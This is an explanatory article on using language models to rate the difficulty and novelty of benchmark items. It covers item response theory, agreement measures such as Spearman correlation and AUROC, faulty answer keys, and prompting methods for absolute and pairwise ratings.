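# Using language models to rate the difficulty and novelty of benchmark items

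## What item ratings are and what they are used for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers test language models. The result is usually the share of questions a model answered correctly, which counts every question equally. An item rating is a judgement of how hard a question is, how novel it is, or how likely a model is to have seen it in training. Evaluators can get these ratings from people, from records of past answers, or from another language model.

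In a hypothetical example, a benchmark consists of 300 science questions, called items. An evaluator shows the items one at a time, with their correct answers, to a language model called the rater, which rates each item's difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The evaluator then gives the same items, without the answers, to the evaluated model, a second language model whose ability in science the benchmark is meant to measure. It solves 240 of the 300 items, or 80%. The evaluator can also group items with similar ratings into strata and report a score for each stratum.

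| Rating | Items | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 98% |
| 2 | 85 | 80 | 94% |
| 3 | 95 | 76 | 80% |
| 4 | 55 | 35 | 64% |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The evaluator can use fewer than five strata. The top one holds only 25 items, so a few lucky answers would change its score a lot. Merging it with the items rated 4 gives a stratum of 80 items, of which the model solved 56%.

The most reliable way to find out how hard an item is for people is to have people answer it, but nobody has yet answered a newly written item, as Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*. Testing items on students takes time and money and risks leaking the items, while human experts who rate difficulty need training and vary widely in accuracy. A language model is a cheap substitute if its ratings are accurate.

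### What evaluators want from ratings

The simplest use of ratings is to break down a model's score by difficulty, as in the table, which shows differences that the total does not. For example, two models can both solve 240 items when one solves 80% at every level and the other fails 60 of the 80 items rated 4 or 5 and no others. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a paper on generating benchmarks automatically, gives a related reason for difficulty labels, which is that evaluators can use them to split a benchmark into subsets suited to models of different ability.

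Some evaluators use ratings to make a test harder. *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark drawn from real conversations with chatbots, used three models (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) to rate candidate tasks on a five-point scale, and dropped those that all three rated easy or very easy. If the evaluator of the science questions dropped every item rated 1 or 2, 175 items would remain and the same model's score would fall from 80% to 69%.

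Evaluators can also use ratings to set the mix of items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends random or stratified sampling over taking whatever questions are at hand. An evaluator who can run only 100 of the questions in a science benchmark might group them into five strata by rating and draw 20 from each. For *LeanCat*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 theorems for models to prove. They chose the cut-offs on their difficulty score so that exactly 20 theorems counted as easy, 40 as medium and 40 as high, because they wanted to leave future models room to improve. "High" therefore means the hardest 40 in that collection, whatever their absolute difficulty.

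The remaining use of item ratings is to check whether a model may have answered items correctly because they, or very similar items, were in its training text. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) includes a rating scale for "atypicality", which runs from stock questions such as "What is 2 + 2?" to tasks with no close published relative. If the evaluated model does as well on the most novel items as on familiar ones of equal difficulty, memory is a poor explanation of its score. The items need to be equally difficult because a drop on novel items might otherwise only mean that those items were harder.

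### Difficulty, novelty, surprise and contamination

These uses involve different quantities, which are easy to confuse. Difficulty is how often some group fails an item; testers express it as a failure rate or as a value estimated by fitting a statistical model to a table of answers. Novelty is how much the item differs from previously published material. Surprise is how improbable its content or answer is, given a person's prior beliefs or a model's prior probabilities. For a model, one measure of surprise is perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to a text. Contamination is the presence of the item, its answer or a close variant in a model's training data.

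Novelty and surprise are perhaps the easiest pair to confuse. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) explain that an animal or machine detects novelty by checking its memory for an earlier encounter, and surprise by comparing what it expected with what happened. "Something can be unanticipated without being un-experienced," they write. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of how people explore unfamiliar environments, similarly distinguishes surprise, which depends on a learned model of the world, from novelty, which depends only on how rarely a situation has come up.

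The invented items below show how the quantities can differ from one another. Difficulty and surprise refer to adults with a secondary education, except in the last row, where surprise refers to the evaluated model.

| Item | High | Low | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven otters each carry three magnets up a lighthouse. How many magnets reach the top? | Novelty | Difficulty | An odd scene, but the sum is 7 × 3 |
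| Prove that a uniform sphere attracts outside objects as if all its mass lay at its centre. | Difficulty | Surprise | Most people would expect the result; few could prove it |
| What is the chemical symbol for sodium? | Contamination | Difficulty | Any large crawl of the web contains the answer many times over |
| Which takes longer on Venus, one rotation or one orbit of the Sun? | Surprise | Novelty | The answer (one rotation) is odd, but astronomy books often give it |
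| A puzzle of a wholly new kind, which its author has kept in a drawer | Novelty | Contamination | Nothing in print resembles it, and no training data contain it. If the author typed it into a chatbot whose maker trains on conversations, it could become high on both |
| What did a certain experiment find? (It ended after the evaluated model's training and contradicted the textbooks.) | Surprise | Contamination | The training data hold the old view and cannot hold the new result |

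None of the four is a property of the item alone, which causes problems for difficulty and contamination in particular. An item is difficult for a particular population. The proof about the sphere is hard for school leavers and routine for physics lecturers. Most chemistry students could not give the atomic weight of ytterbium, but most large language models could. A rater asked only "How hard is this?" has to assume a population, and the evaluator will not know which one. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) dealt with this by identifying the examinees in the prompt as students at US medical schools for one examination and graduating students of physician assistant programs for another.

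Contamination is likewise relative to a particular model's training data. The same item can be in the data of a model trained this year and absent from those of its predecessor. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat training-time contamination as a relation between a dataset and a training corpus. They use the term more broadly than the definition above, to include cases where the corpus contained only the document behind an item, an account of a later event that settled the answer, or many items of the same pattern. They add that "unknown" is often the truthful entry for models whose developers keep the weights private. A rater can judge from an item's text how familiar the item looks, which is evidence about novelty, but it cannot tell from the text what another model was trained on.

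### Validity for a use

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what its users think it measures. This is called construct validity, and Bean and colleagues apply it to benchmarks, where it means the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. A narrower definition is enough for item ratings. A rating is valid for a stated use if it tracks the quantity needed for that use.

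The same ratings can therefore be valid for one purpose and worthless for another. Suppose the ratings rank the 300 science questions exactly by first-year students' failure rates. The evaluator can then report that the model solved 40% of the items that students find hardest. But a subset meant to separate next year's models needs items that strong models fail, which may be quite different from the ones students fail. Students' failure rates are also irrelevant to the memory check.

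Even consistent labels may not reflect how hard items are in practice. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested models on Indian financial regulation, labelled items easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps they required. Annotators can count those steps correctly and still produce labels that don't match which items test-takers fail. The paper calls the labelled difficulty nominal and the difficulty seen in test results empirical. Measuring the gap between them requires data on who fails which items.

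### Predicting difficulty and experiencing it

A language model can provide information about an item's difficulty in two ways, which *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes as the views of an observer and an actor. As an observer, the model sees the item and its correct answer and estimates how hard students would find it. As an actor, it tries to solve the item without seeing the answer, and the researchers record whether it succeeds.

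A model may rate a question very hard and solve it, or rate it very easy and get it wrong. Its ratings and its results also have different uses. If a strong model solves 297 of the 300 science questions, its results give almost no information about which of the 297 would trouble a student. Its ratings might still be informative, just as a good teacher can foresee mistakes they no longer make. For difficulty among models, results are better evidence, provided that enough models attempt the questions, because they measure that difficulty directly, while a rating is only a guess at it.

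In practice, people combine ratings with attempts at the items. Xu and colleagues based half of their difficulty score on five models' attempts and half on two mathematicians' ratings. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had models answer first and then rate, from 1 to 10, things such as how much effort the task took. Even after an attempt, such ratings are still reports and can be wrong.

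### Spearman correlation and AUROC

An evaluator needs a measure of agreement to find out whether ratings track a quantity. Two measures are enough for most purposes, and five of the science questions can illustrate both.

| Item | Rating | Students who fail it | Rank by rating | Rank by failures | Evaluated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 | solved |
| B | 2 | 35% | 2 | 3 | solved |
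| C | 3 | 20% | 3 | 2 | failed |
| D | 4 | 70% | 4 | 5 | solved |
| E | 5 | 60% | 5 | 4 | failed |

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks. Here the rater has the broad order right but swaps B with C and D with E. The ranks therefore differ by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

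Li and colleagues chose this measure because it ignores shifts of scale. A rater that underestimates every item's difficulty is not penalized if it ranks the items correctly. The measure also lets them compare different kinds of labels, such as percentages and easy/medium/hard. However, ties can limit the correlation, and a five-point scale produces many. If a rater gave 240 of the 300 items a 2 and the other 60 a 3, the correlation could not exceed about 0.69, even if every item rated 3 were harder than every item rated 2.

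In October 2026 Xiong and colleagues reported a test of twelve language models as difficulty raters on two medical licensing examinations, with difficulty taken from real examinees' answers. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and seven open-weight models. Without extra guidance, the best rater, Claude Opus 5, reached Spearman correlations of 0.44 on one examination and 0.49 on the other. This is clearly better than chance, but the ratings account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the items' ranks (the squared correlations), so the model must have ranked many items that examinees found hard as relatively easy. Whether ratings of this quality are good enough depends on the use.

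AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits yes-or-no outcomes, in this case whether the evaluated model failed the item. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed item has a higher difficulty rating than a randomly chosen solved one, with a tie counting as half. In the table, the model failed C and E and solved A, B and D, which makes six pairs of a failed and a solved item. E has a higher rating than all three solved items, while C has a higher rating than A and B but a lower one than D. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random ratings would give 0.5 on average.

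A high AUROC can depend on only a few items. If the evaluated model fails only 3 of the 300 items, every pair in the calculation includes one of those three, so a different rating for just one of them could change the AUROC considerably. If the model fails none, there are no pairs and the AUROC is undefined.

Both measures depend only on the order of the items, which is a drawback when the levels are meant to have fixed meanings. A rater that placed every item one level too low could score perfectly on both, and an evaluator who then reported results for "items rated 4 or 5" would leave out items that belonged there. Checking the levels themselves requires a different kind of statistic, such as kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would produce.

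## Estimating difficulty from the answers models give

Checking a difficulty rating requires an independent estimate of how hard the item is. For language models, this estimate usually comes from a table of which models solved which items. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for school and university tests, uses such a table to estimate each item's difficulty and each language model's ability. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, caution that "ability" here means performance on a particular benchmark under a particular testing procedure, not general intelligence.

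### The Rasch model

The simplest version of IRT, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, has one number for each test-taker's ability and one for each item's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability. A model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving one of difficulty 2.

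Software usually fits the Rasch model by maximum likelihood, searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable. At the best fit, the expected number of models solving each item equals the number that solved it, and each model's expected score equals its actual score.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025, *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*). Analysts therefore fix the zero by convention, for example by making all the numbers sum to zero. A difficulty of 2 on one benchmark is not comparable with a difficulty of 2 on another unless shared models or items link the two fits.

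### When the failure rate is not enough

If every model has answered every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which estimates item difficulty for 25 benchmarks, prefers IRT because an item's difficulty should depend on how capable the models that fail it are. But with complete data, the Rasch model doesn't use that information. An item that only the three strongest of ten models failed gets the same difficulty as one that only the three weakest failed. An evaluator who needs only a Spearman correlation with the ratings could use failure rates instead of fitting the model.

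The two measures give different results when models have answered different items. In this invented table, 1 means solved, 0 means failed and a dash means not attempted.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
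| Failure rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rasch difficulty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | −1.17 |

All six items have the same failure rate. But on the four items that every model attempted, A and B got six answers out of eight right, while C and D got two. An item that one of the stronger pair failed is probably harder than an item that one of the weaker pair solved, and the Rasch estimates reflect this. A model of ability 0 would have a 24% chance of solving item 5 and a 76% chance of solving item 6. (Four models are far too few for a real estimate.)

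This adjustment depends on the shared items. Without items 1 to 4, we could not compare A and B with C and D, so we could not put items 5 and 6 on one scale. Peng and colleagues prove that Rasch estimates remain accurate in large tables even when each test-taker answers only a small random share of the items, provided the share is large enough to keep the table connected. Gaps in leaderboards are rarely random, so an evaluator should check that many models attempted items from both groups.

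### Discrimination, guessing and feasibility

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops this assumption by multiplying the difference between ability and difficulty by a number for each item, called its discrimination. If a language model has ability 1 and an item has difficulty 0, the chance of success is 73% under the Rasch model. Under 2PL, it rises to 88% with a discrimination of 2 and falls to 62% with a discrimination of 0.5.

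The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor for guessing. If an item has four options and a weak model can pick the right one a quarter of the time, the chance for an item of difficulty 2 becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 45%. The four-parameter model (4PL) also has a ceiling, sometimes called feasibility, for items that even the best models may get wrong, perhaps because the question is ambiguous:

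P(correct) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Extra parameters usually improve the fit, but a better fit can come with worse difficulty estimates. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that the 2PL fitted better than the Rasch model, and the 3PL better still, within most of the benchmark slices it examined. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried models with more parameters but returned to Rasch because the extra parameters allowed several explanations for the same failures. Their 4PL fit placed questions that no model had solved near the middle of the difficulty scale, because a very low ceiling on the chance of a correct answer could account for the failures without high difficulty. This is a serious fault when checking ratings, because a rater that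 called those questions very hard would appear to be wrong.

### Four parameters from twelve models

The same ambiguity affects one of the larger attempts to apply IRT to benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI-26, first released in May 2025) fitted a 4PL model to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Eight of the language models were strong for their time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four, such as Vicuna-7B, were chosen because they were weak.

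Two small neural networks replaced the standard fitting method, one estimating each model's ability and the other estimating each item's four parameters. The 4PL formula combined their outputs into a predicted chance that the model would answer the item correctly. On answers held back from training, these predictions were right 80% of the time, against 71% to 72% for conventional 4PL fits.

Their main finding was that the benchmarks were too easy. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the abilities of top models such as DeepSeek-V3 were well above 3.0. In the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability 3 solves an item of difficulty 1 about 88% of the time. They also found that many items could measure little further progress. GSM8K (school maths problems) and ARC-C (school science questions) were among the worst benchmarks in this respect.

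Saturation on those two benchmarks is believable. The low ceiling on difficulty is harder to trust, because each item's four parameters were estimated from only twelve yes-or-no answers. If all twelve models failed an item, either high difficulty or low feasibility could explain the result. The three benchmarks with the highest average difficulty (TheoremQA, Chinese SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond) also had the lowest average feasibility. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that low feasibility in science benchmarks comes from vague or badly specified questions, but it may equally reflect how difficult the questions are.

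Even a Rasch fit to twelve models would be imprecise. The variance formula that Peng and colleagues derive gives an item's difficulty a standard error of roughly 1/√(Σp(1 − p)), where p is each model's chance of solving the item and the sum is over the models. In the best case, when every p is 50%, twelve models give a standard error of 0.58, so a 95% interval covers more than two units of difficulty. A hundred models would reduce the standard error to 0.20, and 4,000 to 0.03. Running the same twelve models many times would not help much because, as Takayama and Shimizu explain, repetition reduces the noise in each model's result but adds no independent test-takers.

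Zhou, Huang and colleagues checked the stability of their estimates by refitting on random subsets of the items. Difficulties from the subsets correlated with those from the full set at between 0.74 and 0.95. The researchers did not refit with a different set of models, which would have been a harder test.

They had more success using the estimates to choose items. They selected the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information, which measures how much an answer reveals about a model's ability. An item's Fisher information is highest when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains. The resulting ranking of strong models had a Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.90 with a ranking based on human preferences, compared with 0.24 when they used every item. The comparison involved few models, though.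 With seven models, for example, a correlation of 0.90 means that 20 of the 21 pairs are in the same order.

### Items that everyone solves

Suppose three models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 all solve an item. The probability of this result is 82% if the item's difficulty is −2, 97% if it is −4, and 99.6% if it is −6. Lowering the difficulty always makes the result more probable, so the item has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty. An item that every model fails has none either, because raising its difficulty always makes the failures more probable.

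Some Rasch programs delete these items and others adjust the counts by a small constant, according to *TopicResponse* (2016), a paper on measuring students' abilities in online courses. Another solution is to use a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are likely. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an analysis of a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, used a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. This always gives a finite difficulty, but if every model answered every item, all the items that every model solved get the same difficulty.

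If every model in the fit solved 180 of the 300 science questions, IRT can show whether a rater ranked those 180 as easier than the other 120, but not whether the rater ordered the 180 correctly among themselves. Some of them may be much harder than others for students or weaker models. The problem grows as models improve, and it is worst on old benchmarks, which have the most data.

### Wrong answer keys

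An item with a wrong answer key looks hard because models that answer correctly are marked wrong. On a nearly solved benchmark, such items can make up much of the set that models still appear to fail. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined fifteen benchmark subsets and found that in several, including GSM8K, mislabelled or badly written questions were more common than the errors developers reported for frontier models of the time.

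If stronger models do worse on an item than weaker ones, that is a sign that its answer key is wrong. The Rasch model cannot represent this pattern, and neither can a 2PL model that requires discrimination to be positive, such as the one in the MMLU analysis. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a 4PL model to test whether the answers to an item fit better with accuracy rising or falling as models get stronger. Using results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, Land found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses patterns of answers to pick out questions for experts to review. Evaluators should screen items this way before comparing ratings with IRT estimates, because otherwise a rater that correctly calls a mislabelled item easy will lose credit for it.

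### RankLLM

*RankLLM* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative to IRT in which a question's difficulty depends on which models failed it. Each model has a competence score and each question has a difficulty score. The algorithm divides a model's competence equally among the questions it failed, and a question's difficulty equally among the models that solved it. It repeats this until the scores converge, which a damping term ensures.

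For example, a strong model with a competence of 0.20 that fails 10 questions adds 0.02 to the difficulty of each. A weak model with a competence of 0.02 that fails 100 questions adds only 0.0002 to each. Ignoring damping, a question that only the strong model failed is rated ten times as difficult as one that ten such weak models failed.

Zhang and colleagues applied RankLLM to 35,550 questions and roughly 30 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They left out questions that every model solved or every model failed, about 2% of the total. RankLLM finished in about 0.006 seconds on an ordinary computer, while fitting a Rasch model took them half an hour.

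Twenty people also judged which of two questions was harder, for 70 pairs of questions. RankLLM agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs, the Rasch model on 50%, and a simple count of failures on 63%. The 50% figure for the Rasch model, which is an IRT model, is somewhat doubtful, because the Rasch model and the count of failures should give the same order when every model has attempted every question. The gap between them probably comes from the fitting procedure or the treatment of ties. People's impressions are also the wrong test if the aim is to estimate difficulty for models.

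RankLLM is especially vulnerable to wrong answer keys because it gives the most weight to failures by strong models, and strong models fail mislabelled items. Evaluators who use it need to screen for bad keys even more carefully than those who use the Rasch model.

### Different models give different difficulties

The choice of models can greatly change the difficulty estimates. When Zhang and colleagues used only models with more than 50 billion parameters, 58% of the questions came out as "overly easy". With only small or only medium-sized models, over 30% came out as "impossible". Mixing the sizes reduced these extremes to under 3%.

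Removing models at random has much less effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed half of the models, RankLLM's difficulty scores still correlated 0.94 with the originals, on average. Kordi and colleagues, who had thousands of models, refitted the Rasch model on random subsets containing as few as a quarter of them and found correlations of at least 0.998. These are good results for precision, but a random subset keeps the same mixture of old and new, large and small models, so they don't show what would happen if next year's models replaced this year's.

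The number of models can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. The MMLU analysis used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these included 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of model family and size. This redundancy seems likely to affect the item estimates, though the analysis describes it as harmless. If 300 of the 1,000 models were variants of one base model, any fact missing from the base model's training would count as 300 failures. The standard errors would also be too small, because related models may not be independent test-takers, as Takayama and Shimizu note.

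Papers differ on whether one scale of ability is enough. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that it may be, because all these models first learned to predict internet text, and that shared training may dominate their performance. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls a single ability an approximation, citing earlier statistical work that found several distinct capabilities. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for differences between models by giving each model and item a position on a map. The chance of success then depends on the distance between the model and the item, as well as on overall ability and difficulty.

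If some models are good at chemistry and others at physics, a single difficulty scale averages over both groups, and an item's estimated difficulty depends on how many models from each group the evaluator happened to include. The evaluator can check for this by fitting a scale to each group separately and comparing how the items rank. If an item's rank differs between the groups, it has no single difficulty to compare a rating with.

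### IRT difficulty compared with grades, labels and length

Kordi and colleagues provide the largest comparison between IRT estimates and the labels commonly used for difficulty. In November 2025 they reported Rasch fits for six datasets, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open-weight models.

| Dataset | Content | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
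| BBH | Reasoning tasks that earlier models found hard | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH | Competition maths, hardest level only | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

They fitted each dataset separately and divided its items into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then checked the estimates on two models not used in the fit, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B-A3B, and found that accuracy fell as the groups got harder. This shows that the estimates hold for some newer models, although average accuracy can fall smoothly from group to group even when many individual items are in the wrong group. The check also covered only two models, both from the same family.

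As a different check, Kordi and colleagues trained seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama models on one difficulty group at a time and tested them on the others. Scores tended to improve most in neighbouring groups and less in more distant ones, where they sometimes fell below their level before training. Items of similar Rasch difficulty therefore seem to share something that matters for learning. The pattern was not universal, and training on ARC barely improved scores in any group.

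The Rasch difficulties had little to do with most human labels. On ARC, the correlations were positive but weak for school grade, for experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard, and for two scales of the kind of thinking required. On MMLU-Pro, whether a question was at high-school or college level had almost no relation to its difficulty for models. Some simpler measures did better, but not consistently:

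| Measure | Dataset | Spearman correlation with Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The correlation for answer length on MATH is uncertain. The paper's main text reports it as the highest of all the correlations, but an appendix caption describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative.

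One of the mismatches is a high-school statistics question that fell in the hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro. It asks for the smallest sample that gives a margin of error of 2.5% in an election poll. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537. Neither Llama 3 70B nor Qwen2.5 72B gave the answer in the key. The rounding error may be in the models' answers or in the key. Kordi and colleagues looked for bad keys in the hardest groups and found no systematic problem. In the hardest GSM8K group, they found five bad keys, less than 4% of the group.

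They conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that these labels predict difficulty poorly for these models. A school grade reflects when pupils are taught a topic, not how many of them get the question wrong, so a comparison with people needs data on students' answers. Some of the correlations were also bound to be low, because a label with two values, such as high school or college, produces many ties, and the MATH items all came from a single difficulty level. Still, an evaluator should not use grade level or the number of steps as a substitute for models' results.

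### Physicians' ratings and model accuracy

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer relationship between human judgements of difficulty and models' results. Five models filled in the missing term in 3,800 medical flashcards. Ten physicians marked the answers and rated each question easy, medium or hard. Accuracy generally fell as the rated difficulty rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five, got 76% right in the easiest of four tiers and 47% in the hardest.

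A 29-point gap is compatible with a weak relationship for individual items. With the two middle tiers merged, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.61 (chance is 0.5) for predicting which questions Gemini would get wrong.

The physicians also agreed very little about difficulty. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.21. Most of the other questions had just two or three ratings. Noise of this kind tends to weaken the relationship between rated difficulty and accuracy. However, the physicians could see the five models' answers while they rated each question. Seeing several wrong answers may have made a question look harder, which would have strengthened the relationship.

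Philipp and colleagues also had nine language models rate the difficulty of every question, but did not analyse the ratings. Comparing the ratings with the accuracy of models outside the panel would have directly tested how well models rate difficulty.

### What IRT can certify about a rating

A high correlation with IRT estimates shows that a rater can order items by difficulty for the models whose answers were used in the IRT fit. If the ratings will be used to group an evaluated model's results, that model's answers should be left out of the fit. The comparison is useful only for items that some models solved and others failed, and only after the answer keys have been checked for errors. It provides no evidence about novelty or about difficulty for people. It also does not show that a rating of "4 out of 5" has the right meaning, because the IRT scale has no fixed zero to compare it with.

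A low correlation is harder to interpret, because the IRT estimates contain errors too. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, and a fit to twelve models gives the standard error of 0.58 calculated earlier, even a perfect rater would reach a correlation of only about 0.87. With a hundred models, the limit would be about 0.98. Evaluators should calculate this limit before deciding that a rater has failed.

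IRT can't estimate the difficulty of new items until models have answered them, and ratings are most useful before then. An evaluator can test the rater on old items and then use it on new ones, but this assumes that the new items are hard for the same reasons as the old. For the science benchmark, a careful claim might be that the ratings correlated 0.6 with Rasch difficulty for 40 named models, on the 120 questions that some of the models got right and others got wrong. Once a few dozen models have attempted the new questions, the evaluator can repeat the comparison on them.

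## Asking a model how hard an item is

An evaluator can ask a language model how hard an item is before people or models have attempted it. The model can score the item on its own, which is an absolute rating, or choose the harder of two items, which is a pairwise comparison. The evaluator can also have a model attempt the item and treat uncertainty in its answer as a sign of difficulty. The table shows what each procedure would involve for the 300 science questions.

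| Procedure | What the model sees | What it returns | Calls to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | One item, often with its answer | A score or category | 300 |
| Pairwise comparison | Two items, often with their answers | The harder of the two | 3,600, with 12 comparisons per item and each pair shown in both orders |
| Attempt | One item without its answer | An answer and its probability | 300 for each model that attempts the items |

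### Absolute ratings

The prompt for an absolute rating can be very short. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 a passage, a question and four options, and asked for a difficulty score between 1 and 10. The prompt did not mark the correct option or say who would take the test.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used a much more specific prompt. They named the medical examination and its examinees, included the correct answer, and asked for a percentile from 0 (the item most examinees get right) to 100 (the item fewest get right). They also told the model that some figures were missing from the text but that examinees would be able to see them. The model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a whole number.

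Without the answer, a rater that cannot solve an item may misjudge its difficulty, but seeing the answer can make a hard item look obvious. Neither of these prompts included anchor items, which are example items of known difficulty, so the rater had to guess how hard a typical item was.

Raters often estimate difficulty poorly. In the test of twelve raters described earlier, Xiong and colleagues also asked for percentiles, which should average about 50. Claude Opus 5's ratings averaged 25 on one examination and 20 on the other. On the first, none of the five commercial models rated any of the 201 items above 76, although 41 of the items belonged in the hardest fifth. Gemma 4 31B used only eight different values for the 158 items of the second examination, which produced many ties.

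The raters were better at ordering items by difficulty than at assigning difficulty levels. Claude Opus 5's Spearman correlation of 0.44 on the first examination was the highest of the twelve, but its weighted kappa for five difficulty bands was only 0.20. With a written rubric, the raters used more of the scale, but their ordering did not reliably improve. An evaluator can avoid relying on inaccurate levels by ranking the items and dividing the ranking into fifths, as long as they explain in the report that "hardest" means hardest in that benchmark.

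Kolesnikova and colleagues tested two other remedies on primary-school maths items whose difficulty they had estimated from pupils' answers. The first was to include anchor items in the prompt, and the second was to use the probabilities the model gave to each possible rating, where the interface provides them, instead of only the rating it printed. If a model gives 60% to a rating of 3 and 40% to a rating of 4, the item's score is 3.4, which separates it from an item for which the model gives 100% to a rating of 3. Pairwise comparison consistently beat absolute rating across the three models when neither remedy was used, but with both, absolute ratings also reached moderate to high correlations with the pupils' results.

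The evidence that anchors help human experts is mixed. In one study that Kolesnikova and colleagues review, the correlation between experts' judgements and actual difficulty rose from 0.34 to 0.66 after the experts saw examinees' results, but the researchers measured this on the same items whose results the experts had seen. In another study, experts who knew the difficulty of 30 of the 150 items did not differ significantly from experts who knew none.

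Categories such as easy, medium and hard have the same weakness as percentiles, because the rater has to know where the boundaries lie. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems from the website LeetCode. Its labels matched the site's only 38% of the time, compared with about a third for random labels. A conventional machine-learning model trained on features of the problems reached 86%. The gap probably reflects the site's conventions as much as the problems' difficulty, since the trained model could learn from examples where the site draws the line between medium and hard.

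Evaluators who already have many items of known difficulty can combine the two approaches. Razavi and Powers (2025), in *Estimating Item Difficulty Using Large Language Models and Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, had a language model rate features of school maths and reading items, then trained a second model to predict difficulty from those ratings. The predictions correlated with actual difficulty at up to 0.87, far higher than any correlation for the medical items. However, a new benchmark usually has no items of known difficulty to train on.

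### Pairwise comparison

A rater can compare two items without knowing what a 70th-percentile item looks like. Xiong and colleagues used a pairwise prompt that included both items, their correct answers, and the name of the examination. The rater had to explain what made one item harder than the other, then choose the item that fewer examinees would answer correctly.

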